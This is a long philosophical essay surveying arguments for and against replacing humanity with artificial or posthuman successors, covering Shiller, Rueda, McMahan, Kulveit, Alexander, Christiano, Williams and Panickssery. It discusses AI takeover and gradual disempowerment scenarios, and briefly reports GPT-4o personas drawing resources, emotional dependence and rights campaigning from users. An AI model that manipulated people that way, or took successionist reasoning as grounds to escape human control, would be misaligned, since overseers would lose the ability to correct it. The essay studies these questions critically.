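Once humans are enhanced, Shiller can no longer say that artificial beings would live better, only that there would be more of them. On the total view, that is enough to favor replacement, because 900 is ten times 90. But it gives no reason for replacement to someone who wants whoever exists to be as well off as possible. Shiller says he offers no particular account of what people owe the future, but once enhancement is cheap, he needs one that gives weight to the number of beings.

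An appeal to numbers could also justify replacing the beings it was meant to favour. If the same resources could run 1,000 minds that each needed even less and had a well-being of 1, the total would be 1,000, and by the same reasoning those minds ought to replace the flourishing population. This is the repugnant conclusion again, and it is far from the utopia that made replacement attractive.

Enhancement might even narrow the gap in resources. Uploaded people would not need farms, although the dispute between Chalmers and Schneider showed that the original people might not survive uploading. Enhancement would also benefit some people who are already alive, an advantage the table leaves out. So if enhancement turns out to need few resources, the case for replacement holds mainly for people who accept something like the total view and are willing to accept its more extreme implications.

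### From choosing a child to choosing a species

Shiller's argument resembles Procreative Beneficence, a well-known principle about parents that the bioethicist Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001 and revised with Guy Kahane in 2009. Magni quotes both versions in *Procreative Beneficence toward Whom?*. In the first, couples *should* select, from their possible children, one whose prospects in life no other would beat. In the second, couples who have decided to have a child, and are able to select, have "a significant moral reason" to do so. The change matters because Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, had accused Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. Parents can have some reason to want the best for a child without being morally obliged to have the best child possible.

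The usual setting for the principle is a fertility clinic. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the debate over testing embryos for traits that depend on many genes, notes that supporters of such screening often cite the principle. Savulescu and Kahane can defend it without claiming that selection benefits the selected child, since a different choice would have produced a different child. Bonte, Pennings and Sterckx (2014) explain in *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children under the best possible conditions?* that the reason to select can be impersonal, in that the outcome is better if a joyful child is born instead of a tormented one. Savulescu and Kahane also allow that parents may keep a legal right to choose otherwise.

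Parts of the principle extend easily to artificial offspring. Its aim is the highest expected well-being, and Savulescu and Kahane say in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009) that it does not privilege the normal. It also does not cap well-being at the level of the best human life. Shiller adds that what a child is made of is morally irrelevant. If a couple could choose between a biological child and an artificial one who would live better, the principle seems to favour the artificial child. If every couple followed the principle, humans would die out without anyone having chosen on behalf of the species.

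The principle does not support the resource argument, because it compares one possible child with another and so gives no reason to create a hundred beings instead of ten. It also applies only after a couple has decided to have a child. Bonte and colleagues quote a footnote in which Savulescu and Kahane say that the principle does not address several further questions in procreative ethics. Shiller does not rely on the principle alone, because he thinks the reason to replace humanity comes from all the generations that would follow, while parents choosing an embryo are thinking about one generation.

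Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, explicitly extends the argument from the child to the species. He suggests that humanity as a whole would have a duty to create the best possible successors, much as it has a duty to deal with climate change. He thinks the condition of having decided to reproduce is already met, because most people want humanity to go on having descendants. But most of them want *human* descendants, as Rueda partly admits, so it is odd to treat their wish for humanity to continue as meeting the condition for a duty to end it.

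Savulescu himself has given this argument some support. Rueda quotes him as writing that, if posthumans would have longer and better lives, "we might have reason" to create them "rather than continue the human line". This is a cautious claim, and we could have a reason to create posthumans but stronger reasons not to.

### The best interests of posthumanity

Rueda considers genetic enhancement rather than machines. Parents might make heritable changes to their children's genes, generation after generation, until enhanced and unenhanced people could no longer have children together and there was a new species. He formulates a Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, which says there is a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence that is substantially more valuable than what came before. He does this to test the principle, and he ultimately rejects it.

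Rueda first shows how it could lead to a duty of self-extinction. If each posthuman life contained twice the average human well-being, a smaller posthuman population could still be better than a larger human one on the total view. A strict utilitarian, who must not favour her own species, would then have to accept human extinction for the sake of the better outcome. He describes self-extinction as possibly the ultimate altruistic act.

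Rueda also raises a problem for people who support enhancement but want humans to stay human. They may say they intend only the benefits, and that a new species would be an unwanted side effect. He replies that anyone who takes the distant future seriously has to count foreseeable side effects too. A long enough series of modest improvements might produce a new species anyway, and he admits he has no solution to this problem.

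Rueda's first objection to the principle is that large parts of the population would refuse to take part in the transition, so the likely result is two species living side by side, with new hierarchies and perhaps violence. A defender could say that a mixed world is still better than one with no posthumans. Rueda answers that the principle aims at complete substitution, and that partial substitution would cause serious problems of its own. His objection seems right when the goal is complete substitution, and the arithmetic about families who refuse artificial offspring suggests that Shiller faces the same problem. It is weaker against someone who would be satisfied with a mixed population.

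Rueda also argues that the principle is unfair to the generations in between. They would live through social upheaval and fund research with money that could have gone to fighting poverty. Laboratory animals would suffer as well, and an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project before the benefits arrive. Defenders can reply that the people in between would be enhanced too, and that a large enough benefit might justify the gamble. Rueda calls such a bet inequitable and irrational. "Irrational" is too strong, because by the usual calculation a 5 per cent chance of $1,000 is worth $50, so paying $10 for it is a good bet. The fairness objection is better, because the burdens and the benefits would fall on different people.

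Rueda's final objection is that posthumans may not value what present-day humans would design for them. He calls this the alignment problem, but he does not mean making AI systems do what people want. The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued that people should not plan utopias for descendants who are unlikely to share their values. Bostrom would reply that intelligence and good health are already valuable by human standards. But Rueda points out that Bostrom also compares humans imagining posthuman capacities to chimpanzees imagining human ones. If the gap is that wide, humans are badly placed to judge what would make a posthuman life go well. Posthumans might even find their own lives disappointing and seek extinction to make room for something better.

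Shiller has a partial answer to this, because the designers of artificial beings would choose both what those beings want and how they live, and could match the two. But a designer with that much control could also produce beings who are satisfied with almost nothing. Whether those beings would live better than humans depends on what well-being is, and Shiller says little about that.

### Do new lives make up for lost ones?

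If more happiness were all that mattered, it would be acceptable to kill someone painlessly and create a happier person in their place. The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued that beings with no awareness of themselves as existing over time, including some animals and newborn infants, can be "replaceable" in this way. He has tried to show that persons, who are self-aware and can want to go on living, are not.

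McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees that persons are different but thinks that Singer's explanation, which appeals to the satisfaction of desires, fails. Legal philosopher Herbert Hart had objected to Singer that if other people's desires can outweigh a person's desire to live, then new desires should be able to outweigh it too, if they are created for that purpose and satisfied. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it achieves nothing, just as there is no point in making yourself thirsty so that you can drink. On this view, a new desire counts as a negative, and satisfying it only cancels the negative. McMahan points out that everyone starts life without desires. If satisfying the ones they acquire only brought them back to zero, satisfying desires could never make a life good.

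In McMahan's own account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely the person is psychologically connected to whoever will enjoy it. Adults have strong connections to their future selves and usually a lot to look forward to, so they have a strong interest in staying alive. McMahan holds that the reason to satisfy an existing interest is stronger than the impersonal reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone new.

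Giving extra weight to benefits for existing people does not protect them from being replaced by a large enough number of new people. Suppose benefits to existing people count ten times as much as benefits that come from creating people. Someone with 40 good years left then has a claim worth 400. One replacement who would live 80 years, each twice as good, adds only 160, but three such replacements add 480. McMahan sees this problem and concludes that morality must include constraints against killing people, in addition to weighing benefits. He does not regard these constraints as absolute, but he thinks they are strong enough that replacing a person would never be permissible in practice.

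McMahan's argument shows that new lives do not make up for lost ones, so the takeover by flourishing machines is wrong however happy the machines are. The argument is a much weaker objection to Shiller's proposal, because in generational replacement nobody dies early, and the human children who are never born have no interests to frustrate. McMahan even agrees that there is some moral reason to create well-off individuals instead of nobody.

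McMahan weakens the resource argument by observing that the non-identity problem concerns choices between equal numbers of people. Derek Parfit thought that the reason to create someone who will live to 80, instead of someone else who will live to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. But saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 and creating an extra person who will live to 60 both add 60 years of life, and it is hard to believe that the reasons for each are equally strong. Shiller can still use the non-identity problem to argue for replacing one future human child with one artificial child, since the numbers are equal, but not for replacing ten enhanced humans with a hundred artificial beings.

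On McMahan's view, enhancement is better than replacement if both would produce the same benefits, because some of the benefits of enhancement would satisfy the interests of people who already exist. This advantage shrinks as the changes accumulate. The woman who replaced 1 per cent of her mind each year had about 5 per cent of the original left after 300 years. By McMahan's measure, she would have only a weak interest now in what happens to her then, so benefits to her at that point count for little more than benefits to a stranger.

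### Shiller's three exits

Shiller expects most readers to reject his conclusion. He says they may treat the central argument as a *reductio*, a proof that at least one of its assumptions is false because together they imply something unacceptable. Those readers must then say which assumption they reject, and he sees three natural places to disagree.

Opponents of the argument can deny that anyone could create artificial minds, or could ever know that they had done so. Shiller finds this objection very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowing. But it does not answer the moral question, and anyone whose only objection is technical would have to accept the argument if the science changed.

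Opponents of replacement can say that humans have some value that nothing else could replace. Shiller thinks this value is hard to identify. Artificial beings could not be natural, in the sense of coming from undirected natural forces, but he considers it ad hoc to make naturalness a supreme virtue. He regards attachment to one's own species as an understandable bias, though many defenders of humanity deny that it is a bias.

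Or they can say that people owe future generations very little. Some philosophers have defended versions of this in response to the non-identity problem, but Shiller calls it an extreme view with few adherents.

His list leaves out some less drastic options. Sceptics could doubt that whoever builds artificial minds will be free to leave out the vices. They could reject the claim that good lives should be replaced by more numerous ones, which would matter a lot if enhancement became cheap. They could also hold that people owe the future a great deal, including a stable climate and lives well worth living, but not the best lives anyone could engineer. Someone who takes that last position still has to say how good a future must be, and accept that a generation may knowingly leave behind a worse world than it could have.

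## What a successor would need to be worth having

Shiller wants beings who live better than humans to inherit the world, but he says little about what makes a life go well, so it is unclear which machines would qualify. Writers on possible successors mention six conditions. The successors should be conscious, have more happiness than suffering, be separate individuals, and have curiosity and art. Their values should have grown out of ours, and they should care for any humans who remain. One can judge how much each condition matters by imagining a successor that lacks only that one and asking what is missing.

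### People who want a successor

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. In a talk that drew loud applause, Faggella said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, with humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He thought people should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine.

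Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and concludes that the view is not fringe. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Samuel attended as a critic. She could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot tell what the AI company employees thought. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks the people who hold such beliefs are few but very influential.

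It can also be hard to tell who holds these views. In 2015, Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk answered that he was pro-human. In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers thought Musk was endorsing replacement. The post was only one sentence long, though, and leaves room for other readings.

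Most public argument about AI risk concerns a different question. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said into conclusions and their premises. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers as contradictory. On average, 40 per cent of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts and only 11 per cent about values.

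The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. A successionist might reject that premise. The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of the public, and they left about 42 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, the results suggest that arguments about whether successors would be *good* are unusual.

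### Consciousness and happiness

Machines that composed symphonies, argued about philosophy and looked after elderly humans, but felt nothing, would also fail the second condition, because a being that feels nothing cannot be happy. Such machines could do a great deal of good while some humans were alive. After the last human died, the machines would go on composing symphonies with nobody to hear them, and on the total view that future would be worth nothing.

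The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, says it might be a total loss if consciousness permanently disappeared from the universe. He contrasts a story in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human forebears fondly, and have political squabbles, monuments and art that humans might not understand with one in which a machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no art, philosophy or experience. He expects the default outcome to be somewhere in between, and he could regard it as basically fine or as catastrophic, depending on which features it shared with each story.

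Alexander hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete humans would be conscious too. But it might occur in only a tiny subset of useful ways to process information. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence either way, since brain waves might be essential to consciousness or just a feature of how brains produce it.

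A civilisation could also be conscious and miserable. Suppose each machine spends nine hours in every ten mildly content, at +2 an hour, and the tenth in severe distress, at −20. At a random moment, it would probably report being fine. But its ten hours add up to −2, so every extra machine makes the world worse on the total view. Spreading consciousness is therefore good only if the experiences are good on balance. Faggella can reply that he wants bliss, not just experience. Alexander's list of conditions doesn't mention happiness, though his optimistic story seems to assume a fair amount.

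The same condition can count against keeping humans in charge. If AI systems can suffer, a human government that used billions of them as tools might cause more misery than handing over control would.

Beings can have feelings that matter without being good candidates to run the world. Most people think a dog's suffering matters, for example, but don't think dogs should inherit the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano addressed this difference in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), where "unaligned" describes AI that does not share its makers' goals. According to a summary in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he considers the relation between deserving moral consideration and being morally desirable subtle. Showing that machines are conscious would therefore not be enough to show that they should inherit the world.

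### Separate minds, curiosity and art

A single mind the size of a planet could be conscious, happy, inventive and kind, but if it were alone it would have no friendship, love or rivalry, which need at least two parties. It would also have nobody to correct it if it came to value something worthless. On the total view, the missing relationships would be no loss if the mind contained as much happiness as ten billion people.

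Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. He finds it encouraging that current systems already run as millions of separate instances, but he is unsure whether many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Copies also make it hard to add up experiences, because it is unclear whether a million identical minds having the same pleasant thought at the same moment should count as one experience or a million.

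A successor might also lack curiosity and art. A population of separate machines might care only about making paperclips and be very happy doing it. Someone who thinks that only happiness makes a life good should be satisfied with this, and some people say that a universe of paperclips could be a good one if the makers were enjoying themselves. Others would think it a terrible waste despite the happiness, so they must believe that it also matters what the happiness is about.

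A successor would probably keep some kinds of curiosity, because almost any goal gives a reason to study physics. Alexander is less confident about art. Art may come mostly from a drive to signal one's qualities to others, and music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Ruthless optimisation for a single goal could eliminate both art and music.

Some enthusiasts do not believe that such a dull successor could exist. A prominent accelerationist who calls himself Lumpenspace puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30 per cent and is content with that. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, an interview with Shapira, he agrees that a universe of paperclips would have little value but insists that a superintelligence "will not have boring goals". He also says that nobody can predict how a superintelligence will think. The two claims seem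 hard to reconcile, since knowing what it will find boring requires knowing something about how it thinks.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more careful reply. It argues that people often assign little value to a future run by unaligned AI because they imagine a paperclip maximiser, or something equally alien, and cites a Twitter poll in support. A poll can show what people imagine but not whether real systems would be different. Still, the post reasonably warns against judging every possible successor by the worst example.

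### Values that grew out of ours

A successor might be conscious, happy, sociable, curious and kind to the remaining humans, and still have values with no historical connection to human ones. Its art might consist of arranging magnetic fields, and it might have no concept of fairness. On the total view, this is no loss. *Why I am not a successionist* disagrees and prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if more slowly and with less total well-being. It accepts that an AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing the successor because it would be *better*.

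One critic of successionism illustrates this attachment with someone who loves a forest and a visitor who offers to replace its trees with plastic ones that are greener and rustle more. Whatever the forest lover says is good about real trees, the visitor promises more of it. The critic argues that people cannot define what they value precisely enough to be sure that maximising the definition would preserve all of it. The same goes for love and happiness, which matter more.

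Readers objected that the example is unfair because plastic trees are obviously worse. A better forest might have trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes, and many people would be delighted with it. By the same reasoning, a person in fifty years might know an AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they would rather leave the world to it than to any child they could have. A rule against all successors would forbid that choice, however carefully made. This is a good objection to a total ban, but people today, unlike the person in the example, do not know the AIs they would be choosing.

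Another objection is that human descendants may not share our values either. People in ten thousand years might be as foreign to us as any machine, and someone who cares about values rather than ancestry has no obvious reason to prefer them. Having human parents is therefore no guarantee of shared values, but values that "grew out of ours" need not be identical to ours. Most people today reject the slavery that many of their ancestors accepted, and they can explain the change by reasons that some of those ancestors already found persuasive. A successor that had to keep our present values exactly would also keep our mistakes. We would leave room for improvement if we required only that its values could have developed from ours through reflection, although it is hard to say which changes count as reflection and which as drift.

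Many people hope to meet this condition by merging with AI. Torres distinguishes those who want posthumans to be transformed versions of humans from successionists, who would let newly built machines displace us, and expects the two groups to argue more and more in public. Alexander doubts that merging will happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and combining a mind with an AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that humans will likewise have nothing to contribute to mergers by the time they are possible.

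Christiano considers successors that did not grow out of human values. In his thought experiment, people simulate whole civilisations and ask which of them would be good successors. A simulated civilisation might eventually learn about the real world and work out how to make AI go well here. One way to formalise the problem is to treat civilisations as points in a network, each with some chance of passing control to another and some chance of ending the chain by dying out or by building an AI that does what it wants. The problem is then how a civilisation should divide those chances. A civilisation that would be glad to inherit control from others has some reason to be willing to pass it on.

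One could reply that this brings back the alignment problem. If people choose a simulated civilisation because they expect to approve of what it does, they are selecting it for its values. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a later essay in which Alexander writes that people should ask a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence to arrange the universe as it sees fit. This raises a similar issue, because somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as benevolent.

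### The humans who remain

Even if a successor met every other condition, Alexander would object to its taking over by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He bets that even Larry Page would use a computer virus to stop them if he could. Alexander thinks that basic rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of worth, and that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think.

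Faggella's torch argument does not by itself rule out killing, so an advocate of worthy successors who opposes killing needs to add a separate rule against it, as Shiller did.

A ban on force also demands less of a successor than a requirement to care about humans. Alexander's rule as stated would not clearly forbid the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit's group describes, since machines could outbid humans while respecting everyone's property rights. Ruling that out would require a successor that wants the remaining humans to live well.

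Torres thinks it is naive to hope that ordinary humans will continue to live alongside posthumans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres argues that humans would use up resources without being useful to the posthumans, who would therefore have no reason to keep them. But people look after ageing parents and nature reserves without expecting either to be useful, and a successor that cared about humans would not need another reason to keep them. It is more doubtful whether its care would last if it had to compete with successors that devoted no resources to humans.

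The conditions can also conflict. Minds built for constant contentment might have little curiosity, since people often investigate things because they are dissatisfied. Separate individuals can be lonely or fight, so a designer who cared only about reducing suffering might prefer one large mind. A successor devoted to humans might do less with the rest of the universe than one that ignored them. Someone who wants a worthy successor therefore has to say which conditions are essential and how to trade off the others.

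### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that successionism spreads for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. He says most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they are working to speed it up, and almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. People are also sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and they like to be on the winning side. An ideology on which replacement is good, heroic or inevitable relieves their discomfort and sadness, and lets them feel they are on the winning side.

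Kulveit argues that such an ideology can be assembled from ideas already in circulation. One is contempt for humans as cruel and stupid apes. Another is that the fight against racism should extend to machines, which makes defending humanity look like bigotry. A third is that AIs are our children. He also finds material in physics, quoting the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. The founder claims that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and he wants to help this happen. Even if the physics is right, this is a poor test of whether a successor is worth having, because a wildfire also captures energy and spreads.

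An idea's appeal does not show that it is false. Kulveit says he is explaining why successionism spreads, not arguing about whether it is true, though he also believes it is false and dangerous. One reader replied that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they too get to be heroes with a mission to save the world. Kulveit conceded that several different examples would have been better than one. His account gives people at AI companies a reason to check their own motives, but it cannot replace an answer to Shiller.

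In an appendix, Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that *some* succession might one day be desirable, then treating it as support for whichever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. He also argues that humans could become much smarter and wiser, individually and collectively, and that choosing succession then, after reflection, would be very different from drifting into it through competition. Finally, he questions the legitimacy of succession, because most people want their children to inherit the future and he expects that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. A successionist who accepts only voluntary replacement can agree with nearly all of this, but would have to wait for most of humanity to be persuaded.

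### Deciding without a test

A machine's ability to persuade people doesn't show whether it would make a good successor. Kulveit observes that some personas of the chatbot GPT-4o got people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, although hardly anyone would want GPT-4o to run the future. More capable systems will presumably be more persuasive, whether or not they are better at moral philosophy.

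The difficulty is worst for consciousness, because nobody can yet establish whether an artificial mind has it. Asking the machine does not help much. Unmoderated AI personas that claim to be conscious attract more attention and protection, so they spread. Companies have an incentive to prevent such claims and often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious. A system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently without having any. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one by one gives some reason to think a faithful copy of a human brain would be conscious, but it does not settle whether a machine with a completely different design would be.

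A mistake might also be permanent. Humans who keep control can still hand it over a century later, but once they have given it up or died out, they cannot take it back unless their successors allow it. Christiano's basic reason for preferring aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, is that aligned AI would leave humans free to keep control or hand it over later.

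The value of waiting depends on what people could learn. In the earlier gamble, the artificial offspring have a 70 per cent chance of being conscious, and their future is worth 100 if they are and nothing if they are not. If a human future is worth only 50, handing over now, with an expected value of 70, beats keeping humans in charge forever. If people could wait for a perfect test, they would hand over only to conscious machines and otherwise keep their own future, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. With a test that was right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the machines were conscious, the expected value would be 75.

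Humanity might destroy itself while waiting for the test. If that would leave nothing of value, people should accept up to about an 18 per cent risk of extinction to get the perfect test, but only about 7 per cent to get the imperfect one. Keeping humans in control might also do lasting harm, for example by leading to permanent tyranny or the mass suffering of conscious machines. If no test is possible, waiting gains nothing in this example, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

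## Reasons to want humans to continue

Some people would want humans to continue even if they knew for certain that our artificial successors were conscious, happy and kind. To defend that wish, they need a reason that does not depend on the successors being worse than us.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether there is a reason to want humans to continue depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. Similarly, someone may fear dying painfully but not mind the thought of being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but people disagree about whether being extinct matters too.

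On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, and the absence of humans afterwards adds nothing to how bad it is. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humans is also bad, because of everything it prevents. On *pro-extinctionist views*, the absence of humans would be better than their continued existence, although most people who hold such a view oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

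If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, almost everyone in all three camps would think that each death made it worse. When the last person died, an equivalence theorist would think the badness had reached its limit, a further-loss theorist would think it had suddenly become much worse, and a pro-extinctionist would think things had started to improve. Parfit held the further-loss view. He argued that the difference between 99 per cent and 100 per cent of people dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying, because only total extinction ends the human future.

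Generational replacement separates the views more clearly, because nobody in it dies early. An equivalence theorist should find nothing bad about it, provided that people choose freely and the last humans do not suffer. Narveson held that people have no duty to keep the species going. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive now. So she can say that humanity ends with its last human bodies, as her definition requires, and still find nothing wrong with letting it end.

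The last humans might suffer, though. Torres points out that people console each other in hard times by saying it isn't the end of the world, which would no longer be true. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the sole survivor of a pandemic is crushed by loneliness. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes it is always a harm to be born, thinks the final generation's lives could be so miserable that it might be justified to create a few more people to phase humanity out slowly. Artificial offspring would spare the last humans some of this suffering by keeping them company.

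Benatar, a pro-extinctionist, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody misses out. This reasoning applies equally to artificial offspring. If they could suffer, creating them would start a new series of harms as the human one ended. Creating offspring that felt nothing would not add to these harms, so Benatar's argument oddly favours the version of generational replacement that is a complete loss on the total view. Pro-extinctionists who care mainly about the environment would instead judge replacement by how much land and energy the machines used.

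### Losses that successors could make good

Further-loss theorists have the most to say against voluntary extinction. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy but wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He was not considering a world in which successors replaced humans. The table lists the losses that Torres collects from this literature, along with what successors would have to be like to prevent each one.

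| What human extinction would end | When successors would prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| Future well-being | If they are happy |
| The chance of a posthuman future | If they are posthuman themselves |
| The only known beings that act for moral reasons | If they can act for moral reasons too |
| Unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe | If they are curious enough to continue |
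| Works of art that fall apart without care | If they maintain the museums |
| The memory of people who have died | If they keep the records and care about them |

Each of these losses is a strong reason to prevent a pandemic that kills everyone, but none is a reason to prefer humans to a successor that meets all six conditions. For example, the philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, after which it would be as if they had never existed. Successors could prevent this, since a machine historian could remember the dead as well as a human one, and perhaps better. Someone who objects even to excellent successors must therefore want something to continue that excellence alone cannot supply.

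The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who has written two books about why people care what happens after their own deaths, offers one possible reason. In a passage Torres quotes, he describes "a conservative dimension of valuing": to value something is, in part, to want it to last. If someone says she treasures her friendships but would not mind if all friendship vanished tomorrow, she has probably misdescribed her feelings. The end of humanity would also end singing, dancing, family celebrations and jokes, and Scheffler thinks this explains part of our shock at the prospect.

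Scheffler's point supports continuing these activities more clearly than it supports continuing the species. If the artificial offspring sing, dance and tell jokes, much of what he lists goes on. It would not go on if they were equally happy but arranged magnetic fields instead, so he gives a reason against some happy successors. The designers of artificial offspring could meet this objection by raising them within human culture.

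Another kind of conservatism is harder to satisfy. In *A good exit*, Handfield discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that people have reason to keep the particular valuable things they already have, even when they could exchange them for something of equal or greater value. A widow may sensibly refuse to trade her wedding ring for a finer one, without thinking that hers is better or that everybody ought to prefer it. Similarly, someone could grant that artificial beings would have better lives and still want to keep humanity because it already exists and is valuable.

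Cohen admits that such reasons can be outweighed, and Handfield relies on this. If every future human life would be wretched, an attachment to existing things would not justify creating those lives. This attachment is a much stronger reason against Shiller's proposal to replace humans whose lives are mostly good. But it is also compatible with his suggestion that a token number of humans might remain. Anyone who wants more than that has to explain what would be lost if there were ten thousand humans instead of eight billion. One answer is that most languages, cities and traditions could not survive with so few people, and people value each of these as a particular thing too.

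### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans more directly in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never go well until somebody removes us. He suggests that a human who studied their case and then joined them would have misunderstood the situation, and that we should ask that person which side they are on.

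Williams also rejects the idea that humans need to be important to the universe before they may favour themselves. He thinks the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Humans matter to humans, and he sees no higher standpoint from which this would be a mistake. He does not conclude that the suffering of other animals is unimportant, since humans can care about that too.

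A defender of replacement does not have to appeal to a cosmic standpoint, however. Shiller could say that well-being matters to *us*, whoever has it, and that human concern for others supports his proposal. Williams's example also involves forced removal, as the two takeovers do. Generational replacement involves no enemy to join, and parents who choose artificial children see themselves as taking their own families' side.

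In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans. She also does not claim that other people should prefer her family to their own. She expects them to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and she expects most of them, like her, to want their descendants to exist.

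The comparison works best as an objection to killing or sterilising people, which nearly everyone already opposes. Its implications for people who have not been born are less clear. Preferring one's sister to a stranger means preferring a particular person with whom one shares a history, and nobody shares a history with a human who might be born in 2300. Most people do want grandchildren before any exist, so partiality can extend to future relatives, but adoptive parents show that it doesn't require a genetic link. One of Panickssery's readers wrote that humans can love beings who are not their kin, and that before accepting any successor he would want to meet it and feel the joy he feels when he watches a child play and learn.

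Panickssery makes an exception for very gradual change, in which each generation endorses the next and gives rise to it, so that nobody is replaced at any one moment. She compares this to the evolution of humans from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She could therefore accept gradual enhancement, and might even accept uploading her family and simulating their evolution at enormous speed, provided that every person in the simulation lived a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they produce. She is unsure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on each step.

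Generational replacement falls between her two stories. The parents endorse their artificial offspring, whereas the chimps did not endorse the llamas, but the offspring are not their biological descendants. Someone who shares her preference would have to decide whether endorsement or biological descent matters more. Gradual enhancement and the takeovers do not help with that decision, because enhancement has both features and the takeovers have neither.

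Some readers objected to the preference itself. One wrote that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another thought this comparison misleading, because vengefulness gets in the way of other things people want, whereas a fondness for one's own kind usually does not. Both are partly right. Evolution giving us a preference does not justify it, but people still endorse many evolved preferences, such as love for their children, after reflecting on them. The preference for humans would become more like vengefulness if satisfying it meant mistreating conscious machines.

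*Alignment and succession* goes further and argues that people may have goals "just because you have them", without an objective justification, and that they and their lineage may keep living and holding power even if somebody proved that another arrangement was better. This is a sensible reply to the demand that humans prove their superiority before they can refuse to be replaced, but it does little to establish how far they may go to prevent it. A successor could also have goals just because it had them, and if permission to pursue one's own goals is all that anybody has, only strength would settle a conflict between it and humans.

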